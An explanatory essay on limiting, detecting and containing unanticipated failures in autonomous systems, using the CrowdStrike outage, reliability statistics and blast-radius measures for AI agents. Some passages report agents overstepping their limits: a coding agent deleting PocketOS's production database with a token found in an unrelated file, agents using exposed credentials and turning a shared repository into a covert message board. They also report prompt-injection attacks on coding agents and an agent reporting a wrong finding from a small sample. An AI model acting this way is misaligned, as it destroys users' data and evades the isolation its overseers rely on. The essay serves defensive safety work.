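# Unanticipated failures in autonomous systems: limiting the damage, noticing the anomaly and reaching a safe state

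## What is an unanticipated failure, and why can testing not rule it out?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out its own actions without a person directing each step. Examples include robotaxis, spacecraft and AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by calling tools that change files, accounts or other systems. The engineers who build such systems prepare for trouble by listing what might go wrong, designing a response to each item and testing the response. An unanticipated failure is one that this preparation did not cover. Safety engineers faced this problem in aircraft, railways and industrial plants long before robotaxis existed. No amount of testing makes the list complete, so engineers also need to design the system so that an unlisted failure does limited damage, triggers an alarm, ends in a safe state (a condition in which the system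 can remain without causing further unacceptable harm) and leaves evidence of what happened.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, terms that everyday speech uses almost interchangeably. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause, or presumed cause, of the error. If a programmer types the wrong value into a car's braking software, the wrong value is a fault, the mistaken stopping distance that the software computes from it is an error, and the late stop is a failure. The fault is dormant until the software uses the value, which may not happen for years. Many errors never affect the service, for instance because a later calculation overwrites them.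 Under this definition of failure, a system can also fail while doing exactly what its specification prescribes, if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

A failure can escape preparation because it lies outside the threat model, the schema or the fixtures. The threat model is the written list of attacks, faults and misuse that a design is meant to withstand. This list always has limits because no system can be dependable under all conditions, so the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) calls for developers to make every claim of dependability explicit. Aviation's record suggests that the list itself is the weak point. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the step in which engineers check that the finished system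 meets its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to an earlier step, in which engineers decide whether the requirements cover all the hazards. Their typical example is the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the requirements had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow. Deciding whether the requirements cover all the hazards is even harder for general-purpose AI models, because their developers do not know where other people will deploy them.

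A schema specifies the form that data or messages must have, such as the number of fields and the type of each. Software can reject data that break the schema, but a value that fits it can still have disastrous effects. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) describes a robot that windmilled dangerously when it received a joint angle of infinity, which is a legal value for the type of number in use. Two programs that should share a schema can also hold different versions of it. A fixture is the fixed data or simulated environment on which a test runs, and passing the test is evidence only about those conditions and similar ones.

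### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at airlines, hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, according to Techzine's *One expected input field too many was reason for Crowdstrike BSOD*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the sequence of events. The company's Falcon sensor watches a customer's computer for signs of attack. Part of the sensor is a kernel driver, a program that runs inside the core of the operating system, where one bad memory access can halt the whole machine. To keep up with new attacks, CrowdStrike sends the sensor small content files of matching rules, without changing the sensor's own code. A component called the Content Interpreter compares these rules with activity on the computer.

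In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a template for rules about named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The file that defined the template listed 21 input fields, but the code that fed the interpreter supplied only 20.

CrowdStrike ran several checks, but none caught this mismatch before it reached customers. Its automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, with hand-picked data that always put a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so no test exposed the missing input. The template then passed a stress test, and the first rules the company released contained the same wildcard and worked. Another program, the Content Validator, examined each new file before release, but it also relied on the mistaken assumption that the sensor would supply 21 inputs.

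One of two new rules released on 19 July had a specific pattern in the 21st field. At the next relevant notification from Windows, the interpreter tried to read the 21st entry of a list of 20 and picked up whatever lay in memory just past the end. The result was an invalid address, but not an empty one, so it passed the code's test for a null pointer (an empty address), and Windows crashed when the code tried to read from it. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, a fault had been dormant for five months, the invalid address was the error and the crash was the failure.

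The schema and the test fixtures both missed the same field. The interpreter's design also lacked a check to prevent it from reading past the end of its inputs, which CrowdStrike added on 25 July. The company also began to require a test with a non-wildcard pattern for every field of every template, and to release new rules in stages, waiting at each stage to observe their effects.

This was a case of automatic deployment, and no AI agent was involved. CrowdStrike released the file as part of regular operations, according to its notice *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). Detection engineers had written the rules, which the company distinguishes from the AI models on the same sensor. The case is relevant to autonomous systems because sensors all over the world acted on the file before anyone could see how it affected the first few.

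### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

Engineers could identify a fault behind the CrowdStrike crash afterwards. Automated vehicles can also do harm when every part works as designed, because a camera cannot make out a shape in low sun or because the planning software does something other drivers don't expect. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers such cases in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The standard deals with the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, meaning gaps in the specification or limits of performance. An older series, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions and assumes that the intended behaviour is safe. ISO notes that the newer standard matters particularly for functions that use machine learning.

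ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and by whether the developers know of them, which gives four groups:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The vehicle handles the scenario, and tests confirm it | The developers have found the hazard and must reduce it |
| **Unknown** | The vehicle would cope, but nobody has checked | The hazard exists and nobody has found it |

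Unanticipated failures come from scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe, which ISO's 2021 draft of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* labels Area 3. Developers try to empty this group by discovering the scenarios in it. When a long road test turns up a scenario nobody had considered, they can make it safe by changing the design or restricting where the vehicle may drive. The draft adds that a gap in a specification can be known or unknown at a given point in a system's life. "Unanticipated" therefore describes what somebody knew at a particular time, and a failure stops being unanticipated soon after it happens. Developers continue to discover scenarios after release, and the 2022 edition has a clause on monitoring vehicles during that period.

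A manufacturer can show its results for known scenarios one by one. For unknown unsafe scenarios, it needs evidence that the likelihood of meeting them is sufficiently low, according to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*. Safety standards are generally better suited to known scenarios. Koopman and Widen (2024) observe in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the standards' terminology emphasises reducing the risk from specifically identified hazards. The likelihood of hazards that nobody has identified has to be estimated largely by operating the system and counting what goes wrong, which takes a very large amount of operation.

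### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a system goes through *n* independent trials, each with the same small probability *p* of failure. The probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the formula from which Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, began their analysis at NASA in 1993. The probability of a perfect record is what remains, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves open at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

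*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After a thousand trials without a failure, the upper bound is about 0.3%, or one failure in 333 trials. If the true rate were higher, a thousand trials would include at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use, that they are independent and that the system stays the same throughout. If CrowdStrike had run each of its 12 test cases a million times, *n*, the number of independent trials, would still have been at most 12.

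The rule can be applied to a figure from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In October 2023, one of its cars struck a pedestrian and then pulled the person forward while trying to leave the traffic lane. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the same flaw could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Excluding a rate of one per 10 million miles takes roughly 30 million miles without such an event, and excluding one per 100 million takes roughly 300 million. Each of the 950 recalled driving systems would have had to drive between about 32,000 and 316,000 miles, all on the same version of the software, because strictly an update restarts the count. If one such event occurs along the way, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 and the required distances increase in proportion.

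Koopman reaches a similar scale from another starting point. If critical mishaps should happen no more than once in 100 million miles, he advises testing for 300 million to 1 billion miles. A billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

Aircraft systems must be more reliable. Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion, which means a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. The expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. They also considered whether engineers could stop testing much earlier, fit a curve to the improvement seen as bugs were removed, and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the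 sixth. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how confident an observer should be that a program will keep working after it has run for a time *t*<sub>0</sub> without failure. If the observer starts from a particular form of complete ignorance, the probability that the program survives a further time *t* is *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*). For this observer, a program that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of surviving the next thousand. An observer can start with more confidence, based on the quality of the design process or on similar products. But someone who wants to conclude from a thousand hours of failure-free testing that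 the median time to first failure is a million hours must have more or less believed it before the test.

Measuring reliability can still be useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that developers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini, looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), objected to readers who had taken a universal numerical limit from their earlier paper. How much reliability developers can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. A program that is allowed to fail once in a thousand uses needs only 3,000 representative trials without a failure. The difficulty arises with systems that must almost never fail, such as a car carrying passengers at speed.

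### The heavy tail

The calculation so far has concerned a single failure rate. A development team also wants to lower that rate by driving until something goes wrong and then fixing it. How well this works depends on how many different kinds of failure there are.

Koopman compares two cases in which a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles and its developers test it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, testing reveals every kind about ten times, and with luck the developers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, testing reveals only about 1% of them. Fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million. The second distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that each rare event adds negligible risk by itself but together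 they make up most of the risk.

The two vehicles have identical records on the first day of testing. Later, they differ in whether their surprises repeat. It is difficult to use these repeats to estimate what remains unseen, because Ohannessian and Mossel proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that the probability of unseen outcomes cannot be learned from a sample without further assumptions about the distribution.

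In 2018 Koopman was still unsure whether driving is like the bad case. He put a question mark after the words "heavy tail distribution", and his *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says only that such a tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. Data from older software offer some support for a heavy tail. Littlewood and Strigini cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. In a command and control system that they analysed, the mean time to failure grew about 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures are caught early, and those left over hardly ever cause one.

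By 2026 Koopman was no longer posing this as a question. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* argues that the number of rare cases is, for practical purposes, infinite, because ordinary things combine in ways that change what a driver ought to do. Pedestrians, poles and stop signs are all in the training data, but a person with a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign may be about to cross. If the person is holding up a stop sign on a loose pole, they are a road worker, and the car should stay where it is until the sign turns. Koopman also doubts that finding a case is enough to fix it, and points to a school district that tried without success to help Waymo's robotaxis learn to stop for school buses. He takes robotaxi companies' use of remote human assistants as an admission that they cannot train for everything. This inference is weaker than the rest, because a company might want people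 on call even if it faced only a few kinds of surprise. Nobody in this debate has measured the tail for driving, but the 3/*n* bound does not depend on it. A heavy tail would only mean, in addition, that repairs do little to reduce the risk.

### What simulation can and cannot replace

Most road miles contain nothing difficult, so developers also stage hard situations on closed courses and in simulators. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once per 10 million miles. A developer who simulates it 300 times without a mishap has shown, by the same rule, that the vehicle mishandles it in at most about 1% of encounters, and hence at most once per billion miles. Showing this on the road would take 3 billion miles without a mishap. The calculation requires a faithful simulator and a known frequency for the situation, but the principle is sound, and Cruise relied on something like it. Cruise based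 its recurrence estimate on a search through historical driving data and extensive simulation of comparable circumstances. The work took about three weeks, too little time for its 950 cars to drive 100 million miles.

But Cruise knew what to simulate because the crash had already happened. Koopman writes on his slides that closed courses and simulators test only things that someone has thought of. Similarly, one test with a specific pattern in the 21st field would have exposed CrowdStrike's mismatch, and the company required that test once it knew why it was needed.

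A partial answer is to let a program generate the tests. Random or deliberately malformed inputs can produce combinations that no engineer wrote down, and they find real faults. But people still choose what to vary and decide what counts as a wrong result. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the doubt was now about the test harness and the oracle, the part of a test that judges whether each outcome is correct. A crashed computer is easy to classify as a failure, but a robotaxi that pulls over after a collision is harder to classify because Cruise designed its cars to do that in many collisions.

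Some doubt therefore remains however good the analysis is, and it can outweigh what the analysis established. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of at most one in 10 million per flight, as claimed, but the other 10% have a probability of one in 100. A passenger who does not know which type is which faces a risk of up to about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the analysis was wrong. Long operation without surprises lowers this risk, as does a backup claim, which is an argument that would still hold if the main one failed. If a backup claim showed that the worst case was one in 10,000, the passenger's risk on the first flight would fall to about one in 100,000.

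To support a backup claim of that kind, a design needs protections that work even if nobody predicted the particular failure. Before anything goes wrong, engineers limit how much a single failure can affect. Once a failure has begun, the system or a person must notice that something is abnormal, which Koopman listed as a separate requirement in 2018. The system then has to reach a safe state while there is still time. Throughout, it has to record enough for investigators to work out afterwards what happened, so that engineers can add the failure to the list for the next version.

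## How is blast radius measured?

The blast radius of a failure is everything it could damage before something outside the failed part stops it. Engineers can estimate it in advance without knowing what the failure will be, so it is useful against failures that nobody has listed. It differs from realised damage, which is the damage a failure actually caused and can only be counted afterwards. Cruise recalled 950 driving systems after one car dragged one pedestrian along the road. The realised damage was that person's injuries, but the blast radius included everyone near any of the 950 cars.

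*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) measured both the damage done by the time of an alert and the damage still to come in a smart-home service run by several AI agents. A planning agent supplied a device schedule with one corrupted entry. An assistant read the schedule, and the error passed through its memory into its later answers and its commands to a desk lamp. In a typical run with a late alert, the error had already reached 15 of 81 tasks and the assistant had sent 7 faulty lamp commands. Another 13 would follow if nobody intervened, so a count of faulty commands at the moment of the alert would have captured about a third of the eventual total. An error can spread this way without any agent exceeding its permissions, because each one reads only what it is allowed to read.

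The potential radius describes the worst case but not how likely it is. Expected harm is the average across all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, simulated 500,000 sessions of a customer-service agent, using invented but plausible parameters. The average loss was $1,775 per session, but one session in a thousand lost at least $373,084. A company needs the average to set money aside for routine losses, but the rare large loss matters more when it is deciding whether the agent should have access to payments at all.

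### Three ways of counting

The simplest measure is the share of users or machines affected. *CARI* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, defines blast radius as *C*/*N*, where *N* is the number of agents in a deployment and *C* is the number compromised. In its experiment, one malicious developer controlled a backend service that ten other developers' agents used. The attacks compromised between 8.5 and 9.9 of the ten agents on average, depending on the model. A share works well when the members of the group are similar, such as cars running the same software. It is less informative about the CrowdStrike outage, because a hospital's computer counts the same as a supermarket's. The share also depends on whether the 8.5 million affected machines are divided by the number of machines belonging to CrowdStrike's customers or by the number of all Windows computers.

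Security teams more often count the resources reachable in a permission graph. The points are people, agents, credentials, machines and data stores, and an arrow from one to another means the first can read, change or act as the second. An agent's radius is every point it can reach by following arrows. In *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!*, Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) stress that an agent that can take on a role can do whatever the role can do, so a list of the agent's direct permissions understates its reach. They also note that underestimating the radius is worse than overestimating it, because an underestimate leads a security team to put off protecting the asset that matters most.

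Blast radius is easy to underestimate. Goldberg and colleagues gave two AI agents read-only access to a company's real Amazon cloud account and asked them questions of this kind. In one task, Claude Code reported that no access policies existed on the storage buckets. It had sampled only 40 of roughly 5,000 buckets, and 65 buckets in the account had a policy that let anyone read them. The researchers work for Sola Security and were comparing the agents with Sola's own product, but that product also covered only 55% of the pooled findings, weighted by importance. Even a correct estimate goes out of date. In *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, Parisel (2026) studied software accounts in a large Microsoft cloud environment and found persistent patterns of escalating permissions that a one-time check would miss.

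Counting the money or records exposed comes closest to measuring the harm itself. Nagaraj and Lee define blast radius as the records, accounts, systems or dollars within an action's scope. A permission graph shows a database as one point whether it holds ten records or ten million. The graph is still necessary to identify which databases the agent can open, so that their records can be counted.

### Reach within a damage budget

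Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, combines a permission count with a limit on cumulative damage. The setting is a chain of delegation, in which a person gives a task to an agent and the agent hands parts of it to sub-agents. Software outside the AI model keeps a list *R*(*p*) of the resources that each agent *p* may use, and a damage budget that *p* may not exceed. Each resource *r* has a score, blast(*r*), between 0 and 1. The agent's maximal blast radius is

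*BR*(*p*) = *R*(*p*) ∩ {*r* : blast(*r*) ≤ *β*<sub>max</sub>(*p*) − *β*<sub>consumed</sub>(*p*)}

where *β*<sub>max</sub> is the budget's ceiling and *β*<sub>consumed</sub> is what the chain has already used up. A resource is in the radius if the agent may use it and its score fits within the remaining budget. By default the score is 0.4 times the scope (how many people or systems the resource affects), plus 0.4 times the irreversibility, plus 0.2 times the sensitivity of the data. Muruaga gives these illustrative values:

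| Resource | Scope | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Shared team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Customer's personal record | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| Sending an external email | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Production database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 |

Suppose an agent may use all five and has a ceiling of 0.9. After it changes a calendar entry, it has 0.76 left, so the email and the database drop out of its radius. The document and the customer record remain, but the agent cannot use both, because using the record would leave 0.04, which is too little for the document. The radius therefore shows what the agent could damage next, and the ceiling limits the total damage.

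Muruaga proves that a sub-agent's radius can never exceed its parent's. The proof has four steps:

1. The software works out the sub-agent's permitted resources by taking the parent's list and keeping only those that the sub-agent's role allows. Everything the sub-agent may use, the parent may use too.
2. The sub-agent's ceiling is no higher than the parent's.
3. The sub-agent inherits the parent's consumption and can only add to it. With a ceiling no higher and consumption no lower, it has no more budget left than the parent.
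4. Any resource in the sub-agent's radius is therefore on the parent's list, and its score also fits within the parent's remaining budget. It is in the parent's radius as well.

The same argument applies at each further hand-over. It assumes that permissions only narrow, that ceilings never rise, that consumption carries over and that a resource has the same score for every agent in the chain. It also assumes that no attacker controls the software that enforces these conditions. For consumption to carry over correctly, the sub-agent's recorded consumption must also rise if the parent keeps using its budget after the hand-over. Muruaga ran 99 test scenarios, with chains of two to eight hand-overs, and all had the expected outcome.

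The theorem allows a sub-agent to have the same radius as its parent. Muruaga's default setting multiplies the ceiling by 0.7 at each hand-over. In the example, a sub-agent would have a ceiling of 0.63, with 0.49 left to use, which excludes the customer record. The theorem compares agents only along a single chain. If a parent starts ten sub-agents, each may have a radius as large as the parent's, and their total damage stays within the parent's budget only if all ten draw on the same account.

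### From reach to expected harm

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve, adapt a formula that banks use for loans. A bank's expected loss is the probability that the borrower defaults, times the fraction of the debt it will not recover, times the amount outstanding. For an AI agent, the corresponding formula is

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The probability of at least one harmful action in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>, where *h* is the probability at each step. Butler and Finelli used this formula for repeated trials. For *h* = 0.001, the probability is 9.5% over 100 steps and 18.1% over 200.

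Under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, doubling the number of steps always less than doubles this probability, although they write that it rises "super-linearly" (by more than a factor of two) when *h* is small. If the probability over *T* steps is *p*, the probability over 2*T* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> = 2*p* − *p*<sup>2</sup>, which is less than 2*p*. The difference is small at first, but at 1,000 steps the probability is already 63%, and doubling the steps raises it only to 86%. Risk could grow more than proportionally if *h* rose during the task, for instance because one mistake led to others, but the formula holds *h* constant.

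The severity term accounts for reversibility. Nagaraj and Lee define severity as the magnitude of the harm times (1 − *ψ*), where *ψ* is the probability of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the probability of repairing it once detected. If someone notices 80% of wrong payments in time and can recover 75% of those, *ψ* is 0.6 and severity is 40% of the magnitude. For a leaked document, *ψ* is zero because nobody can undo the disclosure. The magnitude has to be per record or per dollar, or the formula counts the size of the exposure twice.

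Muruaga includes irreversibility in the blast score. Both approaches are workable, but using Muruaga's score as the blast radius in Nagaraj and Lee's formula would count irreversibility twice, because the formula already includes it separately. Keeping irreversibility separate also shows what kind of protection would help, since better backups make a deletion easier to undo without changing what the agent can delete. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) also varied scale and reversibility separately when testing how 20 AI models respond to risk. Changes in scale, meaning how many people or things an action directly affects, were among those that led to particularly high rates of unsafe actions.

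Multiplying the averages of the three factors gives a reliable expected loss only if the factors are independent. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, an attack raised the chance of a harmful financial action from 0.4% to 18% per step, cut *ψ* from 0.85 to 0.25 and made the blast radius 2.5 times as large. Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838, less than half the true $1,775. An unanticipated failure could have a similar effect without an attacker, because people are slower to detect and repair a problem they have no procedure for.

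### Why agents can reach more than their permissions list shows

All these measures depend on knowing what the agent can reach. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that blast radius follows from effective capabilities, which include network routes, files, delegated tokens and services that will act on the agent's behalf. An agent without permission to delete a backup may still be able to take on an administrator's role, find an administrator's password in a file or ask a helper service with wider access to delete it. A warning in the agent's instructions does not remove any of these options. Jarmak cites a case from spring 2026 in which an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds and the backups were lost too, because the same credentials gave access to both. Credentials can also extend an agent's reach into other organisations. OpenAI's *Hugging Face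 Incident Technical Report* describes agents that used exposed credentials to access outside services during an evaluation.

An agent can also cause damage through other agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, defines an agent's effective autonomy to include the actions of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel counts the link only if the two agents' permissions are far enough apart in the organisation. The distance between two actions is *F* × 2<sup>−(2*D*+1)</sup>, where *D* is the depth of the smallest organisational unit that contains the resources both actions use, and *F* is a multiplier from 1 to 2 for sensitivity. Before the multiplier, two resources that share only the company (*D* = 0) are 0.5 apart, and two in the same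 department (*D* = 1) are 0.125 apart. Parisel calls this distance a "compositional blast radius", although it does not measure damage. The definition of effective autonomy is deliberately cautious and can overstate an agent's reach, because an agent that can influence another cannot necessarily command it.

### A worked example

Consider an invented online shop with 200,000 customers and an AI agent that handles refunds. The agent holds three credentials:

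| Credential | Listed permission | What else it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| orders-read | Read 50,000 customers' records | A settings file with a key, db-admin, that can delete the stock database and its backups |
| refund-write | Issue up to 200 refunds a day, of up to $100 each | Nothing |
| notes-write | Edit the notes on orders | A warehouse agent that reads the notes and ships parcels |

The share of customers exposed is 25%. The agent's listed permissions reach three resources on the permission graph: the records, the refund account and the notes. Following the arrows adds the stock database, the backups and the parcels, for a total of six. The agent can lose at most $20,000 a day through refunds.

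Suppose the agent misreads a new return policy and starts refunding the wrong orders. The payment service detects an unusual pattern and blocks the credential after 60 refunds of $100. The realised damage is $6,000, or 30% of the potential damage.

To find the expected loss, suppose the agent takes 100 steps a day, each with a 0.001 chance of setting off such an error, and that an error uses up the whole day's limit unless someone steps in. With *ψ* = 0.6 as before, the expected loss is 0.095 × 0.4 × $20,000, or about $760 a day. At 200 steps a day, it rises to about $1,450. The worst case is $20,000 either way because it depends on the refund limit.

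The shop cannot recall customer records after a leak, so it cannot treat them in the same way. For the stock database, *ψ* depends on the backups. If the shop has a 95% chance of restoring a deleted database from backups that the agent cannot touch, only 5% of the severity remains. With the db-admin key, the agent can delete the backups too, and 100% of the severity remains. The key therefore widens the blast radius and makes the harm within it harder to reverse. Removing the key from the settings file would put both the database and the backups out of the agent's reach.

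### Weights, units and shared causes

People set the weights in these scores by hand, and small changes can alter what an agent may do. Under Muruaga's default weights, an external email scores higher than a customer's record, 0.78 against 0.72. With equal weights for the three factors, the email scores 0.73 and the record 0.77. An agent with 0.75 of its budget left could open the record but not send the email under the default weights, and the reverse under equal weights. The theorem about sub-agents still holds, because it requires only that everyone in the chain use the same scores, but it doesn't determine what those scores should be. Parisel's multipliers and the threshold for counting a link are policy choices too. An organisation can at least recalculate its results under several plausible sets of weights to see which conclusions change.

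A deeper objection is that different kinds of harm cannot be added together. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible rate for converting exposed customer records into dollars or rule breaches. A weighted sum sets one anyway. In Muruaga's formula, a completely irreversible action with no scope or sensitivity would score 0.40, the same as a shared document with a version history. Nagaraj and Lee instead set a separate limit on each kind of harm and another on the probability of an irreversible catastrophe. This makes two designs harder to rank, since one may expose fewer records and the other less money. For the refund agent, "50,000 records and $20,000 a day" is more useful than any combined score.

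Measuring agents one at a time also misses what they can do together. Muruaga's system blocks certain combinations of actions within a session, such as reading a confidential document and then emailing it to an outsider. In one test, an attack split the reading and the sending between two sessions, and the system didn't block it because it keeps a separate history for each session. Agents can also communicate in ways nobody planned. In the incident at OpenAI, according to Zhan and colleagues, agents meant to be isolated from one another used shared credentials to turn a package repository into a message board.

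Agents that never communicate can still fail together if they run on the same model. Nagaraj and Lee calculated how much protection each agent needs to cover recoverable financial losses in 99% of outcomes. A single agent needed the equivalent of $2,245. In a group of 256 independent agents, losses averaged out and each agent needed only $153, but when the agents shared a model, each needed $782. These amounts depend on invented parameters, but agents that share a model will need more protection than independent ones whenever a shared flaw makes their failures coincide.

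How much a group's blast radius grows with its size depends on the resource. If the shop ran 100 copies of its refund agent with the same access, they would still expose the same 50,000 customer records. But if each copy had its own refund limit, the potential loss would rise from $20,000 to $2 million a day, and all 100 could misread the return policy in the same way at once.

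## Which barriers hold whatever the cause of the failure?

The refund agent in the invented shop might overpay because it misread a policy, because an attacker fed it false instructions or because a programmer put a decimal point in the wrong place. A daily limit of $20,000 caps the loss at the same amount in each case. The payment service adds up what the agent has already paid out and refuses any request that would take the total over the limit, whatever led to the request.

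A barrier that limits the effects of a failure can work whatever the cause. Engineers still have to list the effects they want to limit, such as payments, deletions and crashed machines. That list is much shorter than a list of causes, because countless different faults can make an agent issue the same wrong refund. The barrier has to sit outside the part that fails, since a faulty program may skip its own checks. It also has to cover every route to the effect. For example, a limit on refunds isn't enough to prevent large financial losses if the agent can also ship free parcels.

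### Cells and shuffle sharding

Engineers can limit the effects of a failure by making each failure domain smaller. For example, they can divide a service into cells, which are separate copies that each serve some of the customers. *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022), a guide from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, recommends cells, which it calls bulkheads after the walls that divide a ship's hull.

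AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* gives an example with eight servers and a customer whose request crashes any server that handles it. If all eight servers share the work, the first one crashes, another takes over the request and crashes too, and soon every customer has lost the service. If the company divides the servers into four cells of two, that customer can crash only the two in its own cell, and 25% of customers lose the service.

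Shuffle sharding improves on this without adding servers. The company gives each customer two of the eight servers, but the pairs overlap, so there are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible pairs instead of four. If customers are spread evenly over the pairs and the bad customer crashes servers 1 and 4, the effect on customers depends on their own pair:

| Customer's pair includes | Number of pairs | Share of customers | Effect |
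|---|---|---|---|
| Servers 1 and 4 | 1 | 3.6% | No service |
| Server 1 or 4, but not both | 12 | 42.9% | One server left |
| Neither | 15 | 53.6% | None |

The share of customers who lose the service completely falls from a quarter to 1 in 28, but 43% of customers are down to one server. Their software has to try the other server when the first doesn't answer, and that server needs enough spare capacity to take the extra work. The bad customer's retries must also stay within its pair, or the crash will spread as before.

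The protection weakens as the number of bad customers grows. Two bad customers that share no servers crash four servers, which contain 6 of the 28 pairs, so 21% of customers lose the service. Four such customers can crash all eight servers. Shuffle sharding therefore helps when a few customers cause the problem, but not when every server already contains the fault.

Adding more units quickly reduces the overlap between customers. AWS developed the technique for Route 53, its service for looking up internet addresses, where attackers try to overwhelm particular customers' domains with traffic. Each domain gets four of 2,048 virtual servers, which allows about 730 billion combinations, and AWS can ensure that no two domains share more than two servers. Even if each customer gets four of only 50 units, two randomly chosen customers have a 71% chance of sharing none, according to Grafana Labs,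 which makes monitoring software. It mentions the drawback that some units end up with more work than others.

### Least privilege and sandboxes

Cells limit how many customers a failure can reach, and permissions limit what a single program can do to any of them. Under the principle of least privilege, a program has only the permissions its current task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. For AI agents, Jarmak recommends read-only access by default. An agent that needs to change something gets a separate permission for one action on one target, such as deploying a particular service, which expires after use. The operating system, database or cloud service blocks everything else.

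A sandbox is a closed environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe nested barriers for agents, with a process sandbox innermost, then file isolation, network restrictions, request rate limits and a spending cap. The outer layers matter because an agent confined to a single folder can still run up a large bill if it has network access. Huang and Zhou say that the sandbox in Codex CLI, a coding agent, makes its "full-auto" mode possible by guaranteeing that any damage is bounded. That guarantee can cover only what the sandbox controls, which excludes outside services that the agent can reach with exposed credentials.

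### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system for trying out changes, when it found two credentials that did not match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

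To do so, it needed a token, a string of characters that authorises requests. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway a single request. Nine seconds later, the production volume and the backups that PocketOS could see were gone.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he did not know that it could also delete volumes. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the token had account scope, the broadest Railway offers, which gave it access to everything in the customer's account. Crane wrote that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful, but according to Abdelwahab, customers could create tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, though the process did not make the choice obvious. A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion, because Abdelwahab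 describes these tokens as limited to part of an account but not to particular types of action, and a token for managing the production system's domains would presumably have needed access to production.

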